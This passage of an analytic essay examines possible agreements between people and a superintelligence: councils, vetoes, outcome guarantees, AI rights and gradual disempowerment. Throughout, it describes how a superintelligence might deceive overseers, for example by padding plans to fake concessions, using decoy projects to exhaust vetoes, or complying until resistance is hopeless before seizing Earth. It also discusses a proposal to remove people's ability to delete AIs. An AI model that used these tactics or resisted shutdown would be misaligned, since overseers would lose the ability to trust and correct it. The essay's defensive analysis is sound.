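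Rost considers the objection that conditions taken from democratic theory were bound to produce this verdict. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same conditions, so the test is not rigged against everything. His reply won't persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, although even that person needs some way to tell whether the outcomes are good.

The joint council would give the superintelligence less authority over people than Rost's example does. But the superintelligence would have its own aims, so the council would start from a worse position than he assumes. The gap in understanding would also matter more for some questions than for others. People can decide that they want a dark sky without knowing any orbital mechanics, but they would need to know a great deal of it to judge whether ten thousand collectors could start a chain of collisions.

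### Advisers on the human side

Human members could bring AI advisers to help with the second kind of question. The most capable advisers would raise the same problem of trust as they would before a consent vote, and so would the superintelligences that Rost wants to check one another.

A weaker adviser could still help, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A student can follow a proof she could never have discovered. An adviser might confirm that a belt of the stated size would be as dim as the superintelligence claimed. It would be less useful for noticing a better design the superintelligence had left out.

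People would still have to trust their advisers, but that would probably be safer than trusting the superintelligence directly. They could choose their advisers, test them on questions with known answers, compare several from different builders, and dismiss the bad ones, none of which they could do with the superintelligence. These advantages would disappear if the advisers ran on its machines, shared the same blind spots, or wanted something it could offer them.

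Even a loyal adviser could end up making the decisions. Rost describes a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a computer program's estimate of how likely an offender was to reoffend, but not to let the estimate determine the sentence. He thinks this distinction holds only while judges can still form their own view. A council member who always votes as her adviser recommends has effectively given the adviser her vote. She would keep more control by voting on aims, such as keeping the Milky Way visible from every desert, and asking the adviser which plans would meet them.

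### A council that nobody needs

Human members might understand every proposal and still have no influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. Voting and consumer choice give people direct control, but governments also need workers to tax and officials to carry out orders. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to people. The paper argues that this could happen gradually, without any AI seizing power, and that a loss of human influence in one area would speed up losses in another. For example, a company that earned its money without human workers could spend some of it lobbying for laws that suited it.

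This argument is theoretical, but oil states offer a partial precedent. Some political scientists argue that governments living on oil revenue are less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Others dispute how strong the effect is, and Norway has had both oil and a healthy democracy.

Suppose the superintelligence needs human ports and technicians when it signs the agreement. If it ignored the council, people could close the ports. Thirty years later it has its own ports and technicians, and the council still meets every month with the same seats and voting rules. Human members might notice only that their objections had less and less effect.

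Societies protect many people whose work they do not need, such as the very old, which seems to count against the argument by Kulveit and colleagues. Some of that protection comes from affection and moral belief, which a superintelligence might share. But the old also have votes, and relatives whose cooperation the state still needs. The argument is strongest where people have no such allies, so the council should record how much its objections change decisions, and people should act on a decline while they still have something to withhold.

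### Which changes count as evidence

A superintelligence could write thousands of pages of notices and minutes without letting a single comment affect its plans. Decisions that changed after people objected would be better evidence that their comments matter, though the objections may not have caused the changes. For example, under European Union rules, national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to individual countries. If they cast a third of the available votes against it within eight weeks, the European Commission must reconsider, but it may keep the proposal. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a draft law on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. Rost notes that the Commission's stated reason was a lack of support among national governments.

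A superintelligence could also fake concessions. If it wanted a belt that brightened the sky by 5%, it could propose 8% and then agree to 5% with feigned reluctance. The council would record a 3-point concession, although the superintelligence had given up nothing it wanted.

People could make this trick riskier on minor matters. After the superintelligence submitted a plan, the council would draw lots to decide, with even odds, whether to send its objections as usual or seal them and let the plan go ahead unchanged. If the objections were sealed, a superintelligence that had padded its plan would have to build the larger version or ask to reduce it without having heard any objection, which would suggest that it had never wanted the full size. The test would fail if building the larger version were almost as good for the superintelligence. People would also give up their say on half of the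 plans, which they could hardly do with the belt itself.

To judge whether an objection changed a large project, people could look for work that is hard to undo. If the factories had already made parts for a belt of 5% when the superintelligence proposed 8%, the concession was probably staged. If the superintelligence had to scrap parts after the council objected, the objection probably mattered, unless it had made those parts in order to scrap them.

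## Why a stronger party would keep either kind of term, and how to combine them

If nobody could punish a superintelligence for building the belt of solar collectors, it would need another reason to keep each promise, one that outweighed what it would give up by doing so. Outcome terms and procedural terms differ greatly in how much they would require it to give up.

### What each kind of term costs

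Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with collectors, and people want it to leave a gap so that the Earth stays lit. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. However rich the superintelligence became, it could keep a promise of sunlight by giving up roughly that share of its energy.

In practice, the superintelligence would give up somewhat more. The gap in its collectors would have to follow the Earth. If the collectors could not move aside, they would have to leave a permanent ring-shaped gap around the Sun, and a ring as wide as the Earth would let out about 43 parts in a million of the Sun's light. Leaving people the whole planet would also put about 0.2% of the combined mass of the Sun's planets out of reach. Before the superintelligence had factories in space, the Earth would be nearly everything it had, so it would give up the largest share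 of its resources when the two sides signed the clause. These figures also leave out the danger that people might build a rival superintelligence.

A veto over everything has no such ceiling, because it exposes every future project. If people blocked one project in a thousand, the superintelligence would lose about 0.1% of all it hoped to achieve, more than two million times the share lost to the moving gap. Waiting a month for objections would also lose about 0.08% of a project's value, even for a patient superintelligence with a yearly discount factor of 0.99. People could also sell their permission. If the two sides split gains equally, as in the economists' models of residual control, people with a veto over a harmless project worth 10 could charge 5 to allow it.

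| Term | What the superintelligence gives up | Ceiling on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight for the Earth | A small share of the Sun's output | Yes |
| Consent before any term changes | The chance to stop keeping an expensive term | The cost of the existing terms |
| Right of exit | Passage and supplies for each person who leaves | Set by the number of people |
| Veto over works that alter the climate or sky | Its preferred version of some projects | The value of those projects |
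| Veto over everything | Part of every future project | None |

A superintelligence might lose fairly little by honoring a narrow veto. If people blocked a belt of collectors around the Earth, it could put them in orbit around the Sun instead, and would lose only the difference in value between the two sites.

### A small cost is not a reason to pay

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers people who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because it is such a small part of the solar system. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault will not send anyone $77.18 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky thinks that trading for the sunlight, like getting the $77 from Arnault, would work only if people had something the other party wanted and could not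 get with fewer resources elsewhere.

He is right that losing very little by sparing the Earth's sunlight doesn't give a superintelligence a reason to spare it. But because the loss is so small, a very weak reason would be enough. If taking the Earth by force carried a one in a billion risk of losing everything, that risk would outweigh the value of the sunlight. A slight fondness for people could have the same effect. But if people were even slightly more dangerous when left alone than when attacked, the small value of the sunlight would not save them.

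### Why elites extended the vote

Procedures may be more burdensome for the stronger party, but some economists argue that a promise to share decisions can be easier to believe than a promise of money. During the nineteenth century most Western countries extended the vote to more people, and unprecedented redistribution followed. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that political elites extended it to prevent unrest and revolution. They could have paid the poor and kept the vote for themselves, but payments in one year did not ensure payments in the next. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, by the same economists, adds that the threat of revolution often passes quickly, and the elite can then stop paying.

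Suppose the elite can pay the poor 10 a year, and the poor have a yearly discount factor of 0.9. The poor can threaten a revolution this year, but in only one later year out of ten. If the elite pays only when threatened, its promise is worth 10 now plus 9 for all later years, or 19. If the poor get the vote and can tax the elite 10 every year, they can expect 100. A revolution worth 50 to them would be better than the promise but worse than the vote. If they could threaten revolution every year, the promise would also be worth 100, and the elite would not need to share power.

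The theory fits some countries better than others. Serious riots preceded Britain's Reform Act of 1832, but New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any threat of revolution. Other scholars put more weight on competition between political parties or on changing beliefs about equality.

### The English crown's debts

Douglass North and Barry Weingast made a related argument in 1989 about English kings who borrowed money. In 1672 Charles II suspended most repayments to his bankers, who could do little about it. After the revolution of 1688 Parliament gained much firmer control over taxes and spending, and the crown soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates later fell. North and Weingast concluded that lenders trusted the crown more because it had less freedom to cheat them.

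Later evidence has weakened this account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh reported in 2006 that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688. They also found that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Gregory Clark found in 1996 that the revolution hardly affected returns on private capital, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure, though this evidence bears less on loans to the crown. David Stasavage argued that lenders' confidence depended on who controlled Parliament, and was greater under the Whigs, the party closer to the government's creditors. If so, the procedure helped lenders mainly when people who wanted the debts repaid controlled it.

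### A superintelligence that limits itself

Thompson suggests that even a superintelligence with no concern for people might choose to limit its own power. Some rulers have done this to encourage their subjects to invest. A superintelligence that lived off human output could commit itself to limits on what it takes, such as a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share, or to rules for how it decides, such as due process before it takes anything. People would then have a reason to produce more, because they would expect to keep more of their output.

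Thompson says that the extra output would have to outweigh what the superintelligence gives up by accepting the constraint, but a commitment of this kind also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose people make 100 a year when the superintelligence takes 40, and would make 150 if they trusted it to take no more than 45. It gains 5 a year by limiting itself, but if it broke its word it could seize 150 at once instead of 100. If it would get 20 a year after seizing everything in either case, the discount factor it needs to keep its word rises from 0.75 to about 0.81. A superintelligence with a factor of 0.78 would have kept to the original tax, but would seize everything once people trusted the cap and produced more, leaving them worse off than if they had not trusted it.

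### Rights without force behind them

The weaker side in the historical cases could use force. Nineteenth-century elites needed workers and soldiers, who might join a revolution. Parliament's supporters had executed one king in 1649 and driven out another in 1688. According to *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, elites may have to create democracy when they would lose enough by repressing people and people don't believe their promises. People might well disbelieve a superintelligence, but it could lose very little by repressing them, so the theory gives it no reason to share power.

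The vote also transferred real power, because elected governments controlled taxes and troops. A superintelligence that signed a veto clause would still control the same machines. To make a comparable transfer, it would have to give people something like a switch that could cut the electricity to its data centres. It might refuse even if both sides could gain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained in its background paper for that year's economics prize that reformers cannot credibly promise to compensate an elite for giving up power, because once they held power they would have no incentive to pay. A superintelligence would likewise find it hard to trust people to use the switch only as agreed.

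The comparison with the franchise is closest early on, while the superintelligence still needs people. People's leverage at that stage would be temporary, like a threat of revolution. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, they should use it to ask for physical control over things the superintelligence cannot easily replace, such as power stations or chip factories, rather than a larger payment, which could stop once the leverage was gone. Even that control might not last, since a superintelligence could seize the power stations once it was strong enough, just as armies have overthrown many elected governments.

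Other AIs might also give an agreement force. If the superintelligence were a group of AIs that relied on agreements with one another, breaking a promise to humans might make its members doubt each other's promises. But they could treat humans as a separate case. The United States enforced contracts between its own citizens while it was breaking the Treaty of Fort Laramie.

### Rights that both sides gain from

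Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, examine promises in the other direction, from humans to AIs. They use a simple model in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. So each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

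Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs rights that protect their wellbeing, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, but would have to treat them better. In the model, obedient AIs get 1,500 and the humans who exploit them get 3,500. Fighting would give the AIs only 1,000, so they obey. But suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give the AIs at least 1,000 to keep them from fighting, which would leave humans at most 2,999. They would get 3,000 by leaving obedient AIs alone, so no wellbeing right could produce this kind of peace. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe such a promise, because humans would lose whatever the AIs gained from it.

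Salib and Goldstein think rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages would last better. Suppose a buyer and a seller each end up with 1 if they do not trade and 3 if they do. If one takes the other's goods or money without paying or delivering, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so neither dares to go first. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, each ends up with 2 after a breach, and both prefer an honest trade. Over billions of exchanges, such trades could be worth far more than anything either side could seize today. But a contract not to destroy each other would fail because, as Salib and Goldstein note, nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

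For a superintelligence's promises to people, the argument suggests that drafters should look for terms the superintelligence would gain from keeping, whether those terms set procedures or guarantee outcomes. Guarantees of survival and a fixed energy supply resemble wellbeing rights, because the superintelligence would give up resources to honour them and might get nothing back. A veto over the belt is procedural but has the same problem. A rule that the superintelligence must buy people's goods instead of seizing them is also procedural, since people can refuse to sell, but it is more promising, at least while the superintelligence wants those goods.

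People who could trade might not need political rights to protect their property. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts in countries where they cannot vote. Governments seldom tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy trade that benefits both sides. Like the threat to leave, this protection would last only while the superintelligence wanted what people made.

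When the superintelligence is the stronger party, courts also can't make it keep an agreement. People could refuse to trade again with a superintelligence that cheated them, but it could then take what they refused to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation ends when an AI can attack with almost no loss to itself and has nothing to gain from trade. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are that strong.

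They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before this happened. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with a deal that gave each of them more than that. If a superintelligence would win 99% of the time and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect about 98% from fighting, and a peaceful deal could leave people with between 1% and 2%. That is at least twenty million times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. But if the war would destroy nothing and people had no chance of winning, the superintelligence would have no reason to leave them even that much.

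### The synthetic social contract

In the philosophy paper *Against Coercion* (November 2026), Sekatskaya proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AIs. She thinks a superintelligence would take over mainly because people could turn it off, so she argues that the law should make it a crime to delete a qualifying AI, and should give the AI ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. People would extend these rights gradually as the two sides came to trust each other. AIs would pay taxes, accept legal liability and contribute to science and the economy.

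Sekatskaya gives several reasons why a superintelligence might stay loyal once it had these rights. It might have learned values from human culture and choose to keep them. There would probably be many advanced AIs, which would want protection from each other and would help stop any one of them from seizing power. A war would also endanger the power grids and chip supplies they depended on. She acknowledges that nothing can guarantee peace.

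AIs that no longer faced deletion would have one less motive for attacking people, but a superintelligence might still want people's land and energy. The proposal is also much more specific about what AIs would receive than about what people would. AIs' dependence on human infrastructure would protect people only until machines could maintain the power grids without human help. People who had given up the power to switch an AI off would have one less way to respond if it broke the contract.

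### A broken procedure as a warning

Procedural terms could still be useful if a superintelligence broke them before it broke the outcome terms. The expected value of such a warning is

*p* × *r* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that people notice the breach in time, *r* is the chance that their response works, and *L* is the loss that a successful response would avoid. If *L* is 1,000, *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, the warning is worth 100. If no response would work, *r* is zero and so is the value of the warning, however obvious the breach.

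There is some reason to expect procedures to fail first, because the superintelligence would give up more by honouring them than by keeping outcome guarantees. Suppose it loses 5 units of value by honouring a typical veto, and 0.001 units a year by leaving the Earth its sunlight. Suppose also that it values people's cooperation at 10 units, and that this value falls by 10% a year as machines replace people. After seven years it would start to override vetoes, but it would keep the sunlight clause for another 81 years. If people's cooperation suddenly became worthless, both terms would fail together, without warning.

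People's ability to respond would probably decline during those 81 years too. Salib and Goldstein allow that people might win a conflict with a moderately powerful AI and learn not to build another, but think they would have no hope against one at the limit of AI power. A patient superintelligence that planned to seize the Earth could therefore honour every objection until no response would work. Because it can choose when to reveal itself, *p* and *r* are not independent. A superintelligence that is careless or impatient, or whose members disagree, is more likely to give a warning.

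False alarms are another problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the superintelligence plans to seize the Earth. If it does, there is a 60% chance that people will see a procedural breach first. If it does not, there is a 5% chance of an accidental breach. After seeing a breach, people should put the chance of a planned seizure at about 11%, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false. Their first response should therefore be something they can undo, such as pausing a shipment while they ask for an explanation, since an immediate attack could start the conflict they were trying to avoid.

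Salib and Goldstein propose duties for AIs that could improve these odds. AIs would have to record how they used their computing power and disclose information to regulators, and could not increase their own abilities without human oversight. If a superintelligence accepted such duties while people still had some leverage, people could take a breach as a warning that it was becoming too strong for any response to work.

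### When people agree to their own ruin

A procedure can work as intended and still lead to disaster. Suppose people vote to halve their energy supply in exchange for a medical treatment, and later generations accept similar offers. After five such votes, about 3% of the original supply would remain. Each vote might have been free, informed and reasonable given what came before, but together the votes could leave people unable to grow enough food.

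Procedures also give no direct voice to people who are absent when a decision is made. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, about 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, and the eight billion alive today would be only about 6% of everyone affected by a permanent change. Voters could trade away the energy supply of people born centuries later and keep all the benefits themselves.

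An outcome term can protect future people without anyone having to speak for them. Germany's constitution has a somewhat similar protection, since no amendment may remove its guarantee of human dignity. But a minimum that nobody may change could become harmful. If people found a way to live well with very little energy, a rule against giving up any of their guaranteed share could stop them from trading the surplus for something they needed more.

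### A combined agreement

The example agreement could make its outcome clauses minimums that change only by consent, limit the veto to listed subjects, and specify what happens when nobody answers.

| Subject | What the superintelligence promises | Who decides on changes | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | A fixed supply | People, by consent, but never below what everyone needs to live | The supply stays the same |
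| Surface of the Earth | Humans keep it | People, by consent, but never below what they need to feed themselves | Humans keep the land |
| Works that alter the climate or sky and can be undone | Notice before work starts | People, by veto | The works go ahead |
| Works that alter the climate or sky permanently | No work without agreement | People, by consent | The works do not start |
| Near-Earth space and communications | A reserved share of orbits and frequencies | The joint council | Existing shares continue |
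| Other matters that affect people | The promises above still apply | The joint council | Permanent changes wait |

People could still agree to halve their energy once, but the guaranteed minimum would stop repeated halvings before they starved. If the superintelligence could remove the belt, it could go ahead with building it unless people objected, but the belt could not use the orbits reserved for them. The agreement would include no procedure for changing the guarantee of survival. People would keep the right to leave, along with the supplies they already held.

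Limiting the veto to listed subjects limits how much the superintelligence can lose from it, though climate and sky projects could still be very valuable. The drafters could reduce the possible loss further by allowing people only ten vetoes a decade. The superintelligence would then know that people could not block most of its projects. But it could propose ten ugly projects it did not want, wait for people to block them, and then submit the one it cared about. People would have to save some vetoes, and might let bad projects through as a result.

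The drafters also need to decide what happens to the floors if the superintelligence overrides a veto. Suppose people's cooperation is worth 50 to it, a blocked project is worth 60, and keeping the floors reduces its gains by 1. It builds the project anyway. If people respond by ending all cooperation, it has nothing left to lose by dropping the floors. If they withdraw only the part of their cooperation worth 20, the remaining 30 still gives it a reason to keep them. But with this smaller penalty, the superintelligence would also override a veto on a project worth 25, which the threat of losing all 50 would have prevented. Salib and Goldstein also favour small penalties for small violations. If the floors are what keep people alive, it is probably worth accepting a few more overridden vetoes to protect them.

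The defaults depend on whether works can be undone, so the superintelligence would have an interest in claiming that they can. It might believe it could repair almost any damage a century later, when it would know more. The agreement should therefore count works as permanent unless the superintelligence has already shown, on a smaller scale, that it can reverse them. For the belt, it could build a hundred collectors and take them down before asking to build the rest.
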